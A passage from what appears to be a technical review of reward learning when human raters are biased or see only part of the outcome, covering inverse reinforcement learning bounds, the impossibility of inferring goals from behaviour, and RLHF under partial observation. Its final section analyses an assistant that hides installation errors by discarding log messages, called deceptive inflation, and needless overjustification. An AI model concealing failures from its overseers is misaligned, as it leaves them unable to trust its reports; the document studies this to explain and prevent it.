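The average covers only the states the person visits and only the true reward. With c = 1 and an average divergence of 0.02, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.2. Halving that distance requires cutting the divergence to a quarter of its value.

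The reasoning is easiest to follow with unlimited data. A model's loss is the average of −log of the probability it gave to each action, and it is lowest for a model that gives the true probabilities. At the true reward, the loss of the learner's imperfect model is above this minimum by exactly the KL divergence. The loss at the reward the learner picks can't be below the minimum, so it is lower than the loss at the true reward by at most the KL divergence. The learner picks the best-fitting reward, and strong log-concavity means that the loss at a distance d from that reward is higher by at least (c/2)·d². So if d is the distance between the learned and true rewards, (c/2)·d² is at most the KL divergence, which gives the bound.

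Hong and colleagues illustrate the condition with ice cream. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding will never make them switch to vanilla. More generally, as a reward parameter rises, an action that has become less attractive must not become attractive again. If it did, the same action would fit two separate ranges of the parameter, and a small change in behavior might move the learner's estimate from one range to the other.

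This can happen in ordinary planning. In a 3×3 grid that Hong and colleagues describe, going up from the center is worth θ or 10 − θ, whichever is larger, because the person can choose where to go next. Going up is best only when θ is below 4 or above 6, so someone who goes up might have a low θ or a high one. Many real plans keep several routes open, so the condition is harder to satisfy than it looks from the ice cream example.

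Even where the condition holds, c may be very small. For a Boltzmann choice with β = 1 between two options whose values differ by θ, the curvature is σ(θ)·(1 − σ(θ)), which is 0.25 when θ = 0 but only 0.0066 when θ = 5. If the learner allows gaps of up to 5, then 2/c is about 300, and a divergence of 0.01 guarantees only that the squared error is below about 3. Large gaps are hard to estimate from comparisons for the same reason.

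Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that particular biases cause. If the person's discount factor is γ* and the learner assumes γ̃, the average divergence is at most

2·|A|·R·|γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)·(1 − γ*))

where |A| is the number of actions and R is the largest reward. A similar bound holds for wrong beliefs about the effects of actions. The bounds are loose. With five actions, a largest reward of 3, an assumed discount factor of 0.98 and a true one of 0.97, the formula gives 500, which is too large to be useful.

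### What the experiments add

The experiments suggest that the damage is usually much smaller than these bounds allow. Hong and colleagues built three 8×4 gridworlds, each with a goal worth 3, a closer waypoint worth 1, and lava that ends the episode with no reward. Moves went astray 30% of the time. The learner was given everything except the goal's value, which it inferred from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of going astray and headed for the goal too boldly. Others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint. In all three grids, the error in the inferred value grew gradually and less than proportionally with the KL divergence.

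They repeated the test in Lunar Lander, a game where the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The pad's horizontal position was unknown, with 32 candidate values, and each dataset held 10,000 observations. One group of simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines accelerate the craft, and another had not finished learning to fly. The error in the reward again rose smoothly with the error in the model.

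In the test with real people, ten volunteers played a simplified version. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate the pooled games and treated its behavior as the true human behavior. They then gave the learner a series of human models, ranging from a near-optimal pilot to the imitation network. The inferred position became more accurate as the model got closer to that network.

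This is encouraging, but the tests were easier than learning what people value. Each had a single unknown number. In the human test, the researchers improved the learner's model by mixing in the behavior it was supposed to match. A designer who refines a model by guesswork has no guarantee of getting closer to the real behavior. Hong and colleagues also measured errors in the parameters because they couldn't bound the loss in performance. They point out that some environments amplify small differences between the learned reward and the true one.

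### Errors that the Boltzmann model does not tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2024) are much more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They object that distance between parameters is the wrong measure, because a very small reward function and its negative are numerically close but rank all policies in opposite orders. Their own measure is 0 when two rewards rank policies identically, 1 when the rankings are opposite, and about 0.5 when the rewards are unrelated. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true, and do little to examine the conditions under which strong log-concavity holds.

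In their earlier paper, Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which errors the Boltzmann model tolerates, given unlimited data. If the learned reward must rank all policies correctly, the model tolerates only a wrong rationality constant β (also called the temperature), because a wrong β only rescales the learned reward and leaves the ranking unchanged.

The model tolerates much more misspecification if the learned reward only has to identify the best policies. The person's errors can then follow any pattern, even a systematic one, as long as the person sometimes takes every action and the best actions in each state remain the most likely. A model that assumes perfect choices tolerates no misspecification.

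Neither standard allows a wrong discount factor, and the 2024 paper shows that even a slightly wrong one can cause a large error. Suppose, for example, that a reward function gives 98 for entering a room, −2 for each further step spent there, and −100 for leaving. With a discount factor of 0.98, these rewards cancel exactly, however long the person stays. If they leave on the next step, for instance, the −100 is worth 0.98 × −100 = −98 when they enter. The person is therefore indifferent to the room. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same visit loses 1. If every reward is multiplied by a thousand, the person with a factor of 0.98 still behaves in the same way, but the visit loses 1,000 when evaluated with a factor of 0.99.

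Behavior may not reveal a reward term, however large, that cancels under one discount factor but not under another. Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner's discount factor is wrong by any amount, the learned reward can be about as far from the true one as an unrelated reward. The same is true if the learner is slightly wrong about where actions lead.

Small changes in behavior can also be enough to mislead a learner into inferring the opposite reward. Someone with very weak preferences behaves almost like someone with the opposite weak preferences, since both choose nearly at random. If a large hidden term makes their rewards look substantial, the learner can't rule out the opposite reward for being too small.

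These theorems describe worst cases over all possible reward functions, so they don't contradict the experiments of Hong and colleagues. When the only unknown is the value of a goal, the reward function has no room for a large hidden term. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the set of rewards could remove many of their counterexamples, if the true reward stays in the set. A neural network can represent far more reward functions than a gridworld with one unknown, so it has more room for hidden terms. Its training may favor simpler rewards without them, but we can't tell from either theorem how strongly.

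The discount factor matters when a system learns from people's behavior over many steps, but not when raters compare complete answers and the learner treats each answer as one action.

### People who repeat their mistakes

A more realistic model might at least account for people being consistent. Under the Boltzmann model, once we know the reward and the current state, a person's earlier choices don't help predict the next one. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a commuter who can take route A, B or C to work. Although the commuter has taken A for four days, the Boltzmann model still predicts B for the fifth because B is the shortest.

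They propose that a person chooses a whole policy instead of making each choice separately:

P(π) ∝ exp(β·J(π))

where J(π) is the expected total reward from following policy π. Good policies are still more likely than bad ones, but each observed action now changes the prediction for later ones. After four days of route A, the model predicts A. Because there are far too many policies to list, Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that turns a short list of random numbers into a policy, and then infer which policies fit what the person has done so far.

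They tested the idea on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare and deliver soup together. The reward was known, and the task was to predict each player's next action. On all three kitchen layouts, the Boltzmann model did no better than chance. The new model predicted nearly as well as a network trained to imitate other people's games, although it had no human training data and had to adapt to each player within a game of under three minutes.

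Consistency also changes how much a learner should conclude from repeated choices. Suppose one trip along route A gives odds of 2.7 to 1 that A is the route the commuter values more. If the four trips were independent choices, the odds would rise to about 55 to 1. If the commuter picked a route once and stuck to it, the odds would stay at 2.7 to 1, because the last three trips add no evidence. Similarly, a hundred labels from a rater who misread the instructions once are not a hundred separate pieces of evidence.

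Laidlaw and Dragan expected their model to improve reward inference but left testing this to later work. The model makes a learner less overconfident about repeated errors, but the learner still cannot distinguish a commuter's bad habit from a preference for route A. Whether a learner could discover an unknown bias is a separate problem.

### Systematic errors that do no harm

Some systematic errors cancel out before they reach the learned reward. If a rater scores every answer two points too high, no comparison changes. A rater who avoids the ends of the scale compresses the differences between answers but doesn't change their order.

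A learner can also estimate how raters use a scale. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on comparisons with seven levels, from −3 (the first answer is much worse) to +3 (much better). Its method learns the reward together with thresholds for how large a difference in reward has to be before raters move from, for example, "slightly better" to "better".

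To test the method, they altered part of the training labels. In one test they moved each affected label up or down one level with equal probability, and in the other they replaced it with a random level. The table gives the average accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Guessing would score about 0.5.

| Share of labels altered | Moved by one level | Replaced at random |
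|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.828 | 0.804 |
| 50% | 0.829 | 0.757 |
| 75% | 0.808 | 0.722 |
| 100% | 0.846 | 0.532 |

Moving the labels had little effect. The scores in that column show no trend, so differences of a few points probably mean little. Random replacement did steadily more damage.

Afsharrad and colleagues call the first kind of error systematic and say the learned thresholds absorb it. But each label was as likely to move up as down, regardless of what the answers contained, so the error is closer to noise as defined here. It is also very mild. A label of +1 can become 0 or +2 but never −1, so no preference is reversed. A random replacement reverses a preference three times in seven, so replacing half the labels reverses about 21% of the preferences.

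Thresholds could also correct for a true one-way shift, such as a rater who always marks the first answer one level too high. The learner would move every threshold by one level, though some detail at the ends of the scale would be lost. This requires thresholds that can differ for the first and second answer. The version in the noise test forced them to be symmetric, so it could not have made this correction.

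An error can also depend on a feature of the answer, such as its length. Suppose raters judge answers by r + b·f, where f is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, and b = 0.5. The bias cancels when both answers are long or both are short, but when only one is long, that answer gains 0.5. No single set of thresholds can correct this error, because the same thresholds apply to every pair and the error depends on which answer is longer. The learner can reproduce the labels perfectly by adding 0.5 to the reward of every long answer, and no one could detect the mistake from the labels alone.

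The bias may barely show up in an accuracy test, since it reverses a preference only when the shorter answer is better by less than 0.5. But policy optimization applies the bias to every answer. With a KL penalty of τ = 0.1, the best policy for the learned reward multiplies the odds of a long answer over an equally good short one by exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148.

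## Why an unknown bias cannot be read off from behavior alone

We can't tell from labels alone whether a rater values long answers or is merely swayed by them, so it is natural to hope that enough data about the rater's other behavior will settle the question.

### The easy goal inference problem

In *The Easy Goal Inference Problem Is Still Hard* (2015), Paul Christiano imagined a learner with unlimited computation and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. This problem is "easy" only compared with the real one, where data and computation are limited, and Christiano considered even the easy version wide open.

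Suppose the table describes a club chess player. A system that copies the table will play exactly as well as the player, blunders included. To play better on the player's behalf, the system must know which moves were mistakes, and the table doesn't mark them. We can mark them ourselves in chess because we know that the player wants to win, but we don't know in advance what the goal is for a person's life as a whole.

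A perfectly accurate model of a person's behavior only reproduces that behavior, although machine learning normally treats a more accurate model as a better one. To do better than the person, a system also needs a model of their mistakes, which determines which behavior to copy and which to change. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair", and expects it to be about as hard to write down as a complete model of human behavior.

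Choosing the model that best predicts a person's behavior can mean choosing the wrong goal. *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) gives the example of someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the real goal could predict all 100, but if it is slightly wrong about how the person plans, it may get fewer than 99 right.

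### Any goal fits any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this difficulty into a theorem. They describe a person as a pair: a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The person's behavior is then

π = p(R)

The planner includes all of the person's skill and biases. The learner's overseer model is the set of assumptions it makes about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner knows the person's policy π for every possible situation, and also how the world responds to each action. The learner then looks for a planner and a reward function that together produce π.

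Every reward function belongs to such a pair. For any R, we can choose a planner that outputs π whatever reward it receives. The proof takes one line, but it means that behavior alone rules out no reward at all, so a learner that acts on its best guess can't exclude a regret of at least half the largest possible. Bayes' rule leads to the same difficulty:

P(π given R) = Σ P(π given R and p) × P(p)

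The sum runs over all planners, and it has no value until the learner assumes how likely each planner is.

Take someone who carries an umbrella when it rains and leaves it at home when it's dry. The natural explanation is that they dislike getting wet, dislike carrying things, and plan sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate pairs that fit any behavior, and here they look like this:

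| Planner | Reward in rain (take / leave) | Reward when dry (take / leave) |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: does the same whatever the reward | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Greedy: picks the highest immediate reward | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Anti-greedy: picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 |

In the first row, the person wants nothing and acts from habit, so an assistant serving that reward would have no reason to do anything. In the second, the person wants to do exactly what they do, so they can't make a mistake, and the assistant would encourage them to carry on. In the third, the person wants to get soaked and chooses wrongly every time, so the assistant would hide the umbrella whenever it rained.

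Opposite goals can also fit the same action without such a strange planner. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob is betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want Bob's money and be relying on the odds, which favor her. Or she may want to charm Bob by losing to him, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the winning cards. For this hand, the two rewards are exact negatives of each other.

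If an observer already assumes that Alice is fairly competent, watching her play other hands would probably settle the matter. Without that assumption, more situations don't help, because π already covers every situation and the three degenerate pairs fit it in all of them. We might also check whether Alice reaches her decision by calculating odds or by studying Bob's face, but that requires evidence beyond her behavior, and we would still have to know what the processes in her brain represent.

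The same ambiguity affects preference labels. If a rater judges answers by r + b·f, where f measures length, the labels fit a true reward of r + c·f and a bias of (b − c)·f equally well for any number c. With c = b, the rater values length and has no bias. With c = −b, the rater wants short answers but has a bias of 2b toward long ones.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of an object.

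A program for any planner-reward pair that fits the policy π becomes a program for π once we add a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward, so no such pair can be much simpler than π. The degenerate pairs require little beyond π itself. The greedy pair, for example, needs only a reward of 1 for whatever π does and an instruction to pick the action with the highest reward. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also takes only a short instruction, so a sensible explanation of a person and its exact opposite are almost equally simple.

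These claims depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the program "0" produces the correct pair and every other pair needs an extremely long program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude this by considering only "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign add little to a program's length. They acknowledge that there is no settled definition of a reasonable language.

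This loophole doesn't help a learner much, because we would need to know the correct pair to design a language that favors it. The small differences that remain in ordinary languages are arbitrary. If a language had a built-in command for finding the smallest number but none for the largest, the anti-greedy planner would be shorter than the greedy one. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's probability, so a difference of ten bits makes one explanation about a thousand times more likely than the other. A quirk of the language would then make the learner confident about what the person wants. More data would never correct this confidence, because both explanations predict the same behavior.

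Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible explanation of a person is much more complex than the degenerate ones. They offer this as a conjecture, since a formal definition of "sensible" would already come close to solving the problem. Their main reason is that a sensible explanation has to include the size of every bias. For anchoring, where an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for something, it would have to include how strong the effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

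This is the weakest part of the argument. Human behavior is very complex, so the complexity of a sensible explanation proves little. If the brain contains something like a set of goals and a separate planning process, the shortest program for the behavior might include both. The sensible pair could then be the simplest, with the degenerate pairs slightly longer because they are built from it. But a learner that relies on this is making an assumption about how human brains are organized. Even if the assumption holds, specifying the exact opposite of the sensible pair would take only one more short instruction.

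### Assuming that people are nearly rational

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well a learner performs when it makes weaker assumptions instead of assuming a specific bias. They simulated six kinds of people walking through 14×14 grids with seven reward squares. One kind planned perfectly, two gave too much weight to immediate rewards, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident about where its moves would lead, and one was underconfident. They simulated each kind with and without Boltzmann noise, making twelve in all.

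A neural network represented the unknown planner, taking a map and a reward function as input and producing a policy. The learner could adjust either the network or the rewards until the policy matched the simulated person's behavior.

Shah and colleagues assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way in every grid. This isn't enough, because a person who always does the opposite of what they want also plans in the same way everywhere. So they tried two additional assumptions. In one version, they gave the learner the rewards in 7,000 grids, and it learned the planner from those and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. In the other, they gave it no rewards but first trained its network to imitate a perfect planner, so that the search began near rationality. For comparison, they trained the same network to imitate perfect or Boltzmann-rational planners and then kept it fixed.

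The table shows how much of the available true reward a system earned by planning for the inferred reward.

| What the learner assumed | Average over the twelve | Worst of the twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect planning | 67.0% | 7.0% |
| Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 70.7% |
| Unknown planner, some rewards known | 89.5% | 79.2% |
| Unknown planner, near-rational start | 86.4% | 75.8% |
| Unknown planner, no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% |

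The last row illustrates the impossibility result. It also supports Christiano's point about prediction, because this learner predicted behavior best. When the researchers moved the walls, it predicted 72.4% of the perfect planner's actions, compared with 63.6% for the learner with a near-rational start. Yet it learned almost nothing about the goal. Its score was the same for all twelve simulated people, which suggests that the rewards it inferred had little to do with the person it was observing.

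Shah and colleagues were lukewarm about the successful versions because a neural network is an imprecise planner. A learner that used an exact planning algorithm instead, and assumed near-perfect planning, recovered 98.1% of the reward when learning from the perfect planner, about ten points more than the versions that learned the planner. They concluded that this loss of precision far outweighs the benefit of learning the biases. Their detailed results favor learning more than that conclusion suggests. The exact algorithm was better for all six noise-free people, including the biased ones, but it earned only 8.7% with two of the noisy ones and averaged 71.9% overall. A designer who doesn't know what kind of errors to expect would do better with the learned planner.

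Weaker assumptions can also limit what a learner can infer. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers a person whose average regret shrinks to zero as they gain experience. If the learner assumes nothing more, it can generally identify only the person's preferred action in each state. If it assumes Boltzmann rationality, it can also bound the error in its estimate of the person's rewards.

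A learner may do well by treating a bias as possible without assuming it is present. Steinhardt and Evans simulated Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and does it on the last possible day. After six days, a learner that assumed noisy but otherwise optimal planning was very confident that she didn't care about the paper. Another learner, which also considered that she might give too much weight to the present, never became confident that she didn't care. The researchers had given the second learner a better list of possible planners, based on what psychologists know about procrastination.

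### Testing people instead of watching them

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, studied whether an observer can detect a bias by intervening. In their model, a person repeatedly chooses between options that either succeed or fail, and learns which option is best. A biased person misperceives some outcomes. Suppose two options succeed 20% and 60% of the time, but the person remembers half of all failures as successes. They will behave exactly like an unbiased person whose options succeed 60% and 80% of the time. Biechy and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish such people using only their choices, and the classifiers were right 50% of the time, no better than chance.

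The observer in this model doesn't see the outcomes. If it did, it could tell the two people apart, so this ambiguity is milder than the one Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

Deliberately causing failures can expose confirmation bias, which leads people to discount bad results from an option they already believe in. An unbiased person soon abandons an option that keeps failing, while a biased one keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row were enough to separate the two types reliably. But the test can't detect a bias that makes someone overlook some successes but always recognize failures, because that person reacts to forced failures just as an unbiased person would.

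Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that 16 consecutive failures would be far too disruptive for real users, and that their guarantees hold only for the types of people in their model. All of these people want successes and learn by the same rule, so the observer knows the goal from the start and only has to identify the bias.

### Borrowing people's judgments about each other

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that their theorem applies to human observers too, even though people infer each other's goals all the time, apparently without difficulty. If a friend walks to a café that has already closed, we conclude that they wanted a coffee and didn't know the opening hours. Since people often agree about who is being irrational, Armstrong and Mindermann reason that people must share "normative assumptions", which don't come from observing behavior. Examples are that people are fairly good at getting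 what they want, and that being swayed by an irrelevant number is a mistake while liking chocolate isn't.

The agreement is only partial. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behavior in systematically different ways, and that people give different answers about their own values depending on the order of the questions. Even so, most raters and developers would probably agree that a preference for confident falsehoods is an error.

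A learner might pick up these assumptions from what people write. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which a few labeled examples teach the learner to tell biases from preferences. It can then use psychology papers, encyclopedias and novels as evidence about what people want. In the pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too entangled for a few examples to separate, and the learner treats a psychology paper as just more human behavior. Writing "I wish I exercised more" is also behavior, so the learner must assume something about when such statements are sincere.

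Recent work with language models gives the optimistic scenario some support. Horter, Markham and colleagues (*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, 2026) used a language model to estimate how likely each preference label was to reflect a known cognitive bias. They then gave suspect labels a lower rationality constant β, which reduced their influence on the reward model. The test questions covered 29 biases, and for each sound label the researchers created three that favored the biased answer. A language model answered correctly 42.4% of the time before any training on these labels, 1.8% after ordinary training, and 67.6% after training with the adjustment.

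If three labels favor the biased answer for every one that favors the sound answer, the reward model will prefer the sound answer only if the sound label's β is more than three times that of each biased label. The judge must therefore separate the labels to distrust from the rest by a wide margin. For biases it recognized more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points, but for the four biases where its verdicts were close to guesswork, accuracy rose by at most one point.

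In another test, half the labels favored each answer, so they contained no information about which was better. Accuracy still rose from 47.9% to 82.7%, and all of that gain must have come from the judge. The judge had the direction of some biases backwards, and Horter and colleagues used 20 labeled examples of each bias to correct the sign. Those examples are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. The method works well when the judge's standard for a mistake is right, as it was for these textbook biases with known answers. Horter and colleagues warn that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences could be paternalistic.

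Language models may also misjudge how people behave. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng et al., 2024) compared models such as GPT-4o with a large dataset of human decisions and found that the models expected people to choose more rationally than they did. The models also drew conclusions from other people's choices that closely matched those of human observers. Models may therefore learn people's shared assumptions along with the errors in them. Newer models could be better at this, but *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that reasoning models maximize expected gains by default when making their own choices, so they are not a natural stand-in for a fallible rater.

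### Where a simple error model is good enough

Christiano grants that simple error models work in narrow domains, where people behave almost rationally. A system can learn to drive from one place to another by watching drivers and treating their mistakes as noise. Christiano doubts that this would work for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies. On a drive, we know roughly what the driver wants and can see whether the car arrived, so we would soon notice a bad error model. We cannot check a city plan this way, because the designer's goals are part of what is in dispute.

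Feedback on language models covers a similar range. When raters compare two answers to a simple sum, their goal is known, and developers can measure their errors against the right answer. Developers can then apply that error model to questions without an answer key, as Shah and colleagues did with their grids, but only by assuming that people err in the same way on both. This assumption is safer for another sum than for a hundred-page business plan. Making no assumption can be riskier than making a wrong one, since the learner that made none in the grid experiment earned 2.6% of the available reward, far less than one that wrongly assumed Boltzmann noise.

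## Overseers who judge from what they can see

Developers often know what their raters could and couldn't see, which is one cause of the raters' mistakes. Someone who gives ChatGPT's answer a thumbs-up usually hasn't read the web pages behind it, and someone checking a coding assistant may see only a log. Such raters can be honest and consistent and still reward the wrong behavior. Lang and colleagues worked out what RLHF learns from them, and whether a learner does better if it models what they believe.

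### What standard RLHF learns from a partial view

Call everything that happens in one attempt at a task a trajectory, s, and let G(s) be its true return. The overseer sees only an observation o, such as a log, and forms a belief B(s | o), the probability that trajectory s lies behind it. The belief can be any probability distribution, including one skewed by confirmation bias. The apparent return is the average return under this belief:

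apparent return of o = Σ B(s | o)·G(s)

The overseer is Boltzmann-rational, but compares apparent returns instead of true ones.

Standard RLHF treats the labels as comparisons of the trajectories themselves. Suppose each trajectory always produces the same observation. With unlimited comparisons, the learner can invert the sigmoid as usual, but it recovers the apparent return of each trajectory's observation, written G_obs(s). Policy optimization then maximizes the policy's average apparent return, J_obs, instead of its average true return, J. Lang and colleagues show that the same applies to DPO.

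If one trajectory can produce several different logs, the observed choice rates are averages over several sigmoids. Applying the inverse sigmoid to an average doesn't give the average apparent return, so the result no longer holds exactly.

This error is a systematic bias, because it recurs whenever a trajectory produces the same misleading log.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A trajectory's overestimation error is the amount by which it looks better than it is, and its underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse:

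E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))
E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

Lang and colleagues average these errors over a policy's trajectories and use the averages to define two kinds of failure relative to a reference policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error than the reference and looks better to the overseer. It shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error than the reference but is actually worse. Neither definition requires intent to deceive.

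Overjustification can do harm even though it leaves the overseer better informed. The paper's example is a PhD student who meets with an advisor for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest on next steps, but instead spends the whole hour on last week. The advisor learns more about the work, but the project suffers because no time is left to discuss what to do next.

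Deceptive inflation and overjustification are the only ways to fail when observations are deterministic (Theorem 4.5). A policy that looks best but isn't truly optimal must show at least one of them relative to any truly optimal policy that doesn't look best.

The proof is short. For every trajectory, G_obs − G equals E⁺ − E⁻, because at most one of the two errors is above zero. Averaging over a policy's trajectories gives

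J_obs − J = average E⁺ − average E⁻

The best-looking policy looks better than the optimal one but is actually worse, so the left-hand side is larger for it. The right-hand side must be larger too, so the policy must have a higher average E⁺ or a lower average E⁻. A higher E⁺ in a policy that looks better is deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ in a policy that is actually worse is overjustification.

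The theorem doesn't establish how much true return the policy loses or how often training will fail. A policy can look better than it is and still be the best one available, so the theorem also doesn't imply that every overestimate is a failure.

### An assistant that can hide its errors

In the main example of Lang and colleagues, an assistant installs graphics drivers and can then try installing CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards. The drivers are worth 1 and CUDA is worth another 10, while a failed CUDA installation subtracts 5. A failure normally leaves an error message in the log, but the assistant can add a short command that discards error messages. The overseer dislikes this, so a hidden failure subtracts 5 + r.

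After a hidden failure, the log shows only that the drivers were installed, exactly as if the assistant had stopped there. Let p be the probability the overseer gives to a hidden failure on seeing such a log. This is the overseer's suspicion. The apparent return of the log is

(1 − p)·1 + p·(1 − 5 − r) = 1 − p·(5 + r)

A visible failure has a return of 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding a failure therefore looks better than showing it whenever 1 − p·(5 + r) is above −4, which means

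p < 5/(5 + r)

With r = 1, the threshold is 83%, so an overseer who is 80% sure that a silent log conceals a failure will still reward hiding. An overseer who minds being misled more needs less suspicion to prevent hiding, and with r = 5 the threshold falls to 50%.

The table gives the true and apparent returns of the three sensible policies for r = 1.

| Policy after installing the drivers | True return | Apparent return, 50% suspicion | Apparent return, 90% suspicion |
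|---|---|---|---|
| *CUDA succeeds half the time* | | | |
| Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| *CUDA succeeds one time in ten* | | | |
| Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, show errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

When CUDA succeeds half the time, the assistant should install it and show any errors. If the overseer's suspicion is 50%, training favors hiding the errors, which is deceptive inflation, but at 90% it favors the right policy. Lang and colleagues trained policies in this setting with many combinations of r and suspicion, and the learned action switched where the formula predicts.

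When CUDA succeeds only one time in ten, the assistant should stop after the drivers, but no level of suspicion makes training favor this. An installation with hidden errors looks like a success if it succeeds and like stopping if it fails, so it always looks better than stopping. At 50% suspicion, training favors hiding errors. At 90%, stopping looks too much like a cover-up, so training favors overjustification, in which the assistant attempts an installation that will probably fail and leaves the errors visible.

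In a second example, the assistant installs Python, for a reward of 1, and can then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. The installation succeeds half the time, which adds 5, and fails otherwise, which subtracts 1. The default setting reports only failures. A verbose setting also reports success, but gives the user a long log, which subtracts 1. The best policy is to install NumPy with the default setting, for a true return of 3.

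If only Python appears in the log, either NumPy installed without a log message or the assistant never tried to install it. An overseer who is 90% sure that NumPy installed values this log at 5.5, so training favors stopping after Python. An overseer who is 10% sure values it at 1.5, so training favors the verbose setting, which has an apparent return of 2.5. The default setting can never look best, because its successes look the same as stopping and its failures look worse.

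Both examples go wrong because the overseer's belief doesn't depend on which policy produced the log. Lang and colleagues prove that if the overseer knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about it, J_obs would equal J. An overseer who knew that an assistant hides every error would interpret each silent log as a failure, so the assistant would gain nothing by hiding errors. But the policy changes during training, and an overseer who knew it that well would have little need for the logs.

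### What a learner gains from knowing the belief

If the learner knows B and fits rewards to the overseer's actual choice rule, this sometimes solves the problem completely. Suppose two options are worth −1 and 2, and the overseer recognizes each one correctly two times in three, knows this, and initially considers both equally likely. The option that looks like the first has an apparent return of (2/3)·(−1) + (1/3)·2 = 0, and the other has an apparent return of 1. The labels reflect a gap of 1, from which a learner that knows B can recover the true gap of 3.

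The general result is Theorem 5.2. Write B as a matrix with a row for each observation and a column for each trajectory, so that B·G lists the apparent returns. Let Γ be the matrix that turns rewards for states into returns for trajectories. A return function G̃ then produces the same choice probabilities as the true G exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ

where c is a constant. The kernel, ker B, contains every change to the returns that leaves all apparent returns the same. The image, im Γ, contains every return function that some assignment of rewards to states could produce. Lang and colleagues call their intersection the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the labels determine the returns up to a constant. Otherwise, even unlimited feedback leaves several candidates, which may favor different policies.

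The CUDA example has such an ambiguity. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was discarding errors, so the learner can infer from the labels only the average reward of these two outcomes, weighted by how likely the overseer thinks each is. If the overseer thinks them equally likely, a reward of 10 for both fits the labels as well as −90 for success with errors shown and 110 for success with errors hidden. A learner that settles on the second pair will hide errors, even though its model of the overseer is perfect.

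The NumPy example has no ambiguity, because the learner can work out the return of stopping after Python from other logs. It adds the return of installing Python and then visibly failing on NumPy (0) to the return of doing nothing (0), then subtracts the return of visibly failing on NumPy without Python (−1), which gives 1. If the ambiguous log has an apparent return of 5.5 and the overseer is 90% sure that NumPy was installed, a quiet success must have a return of (5.5 − 0.1·1)/0.9 = 6.

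Knowing B can even do harm. Suppose options *a* and *b* look identical and are worth 1 each, while *c* looks different and is worth 2. Standard RLHF correctly picks *c*. But if the overseer thinks *a* and *b* equally likely when seeing either one, values of 5 for *a* and −3 for *b* also fit the labels, because they average 1. A learner that knows B could settle on these values and pick *a*. It therefore needs some way to choose among the candidate values or to act cautiously, which Lang and colleagues leave open.

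They tested the idea by training two learners, a standard one and one that was given B, on four versions of the installation examples, all with r = 1. Both learners received a simulated overseer's exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of trajectories.

| Task, chance of success, overseer's belief | Best policy | Standard RLHF | RLHF that knows B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50%, 50% suspicion | Install, show errors | Install, hide errors | Install, hide errors |
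| CUDA, 10%, 90% suspicion | Stop | Install, show errors | Stop |
| NumPy, 50%, 90% trust | Install quietly | Stop | Install quietly |
| NumPy, 50%, 10% trust | Install quietly | Install with long log | Install quietly |

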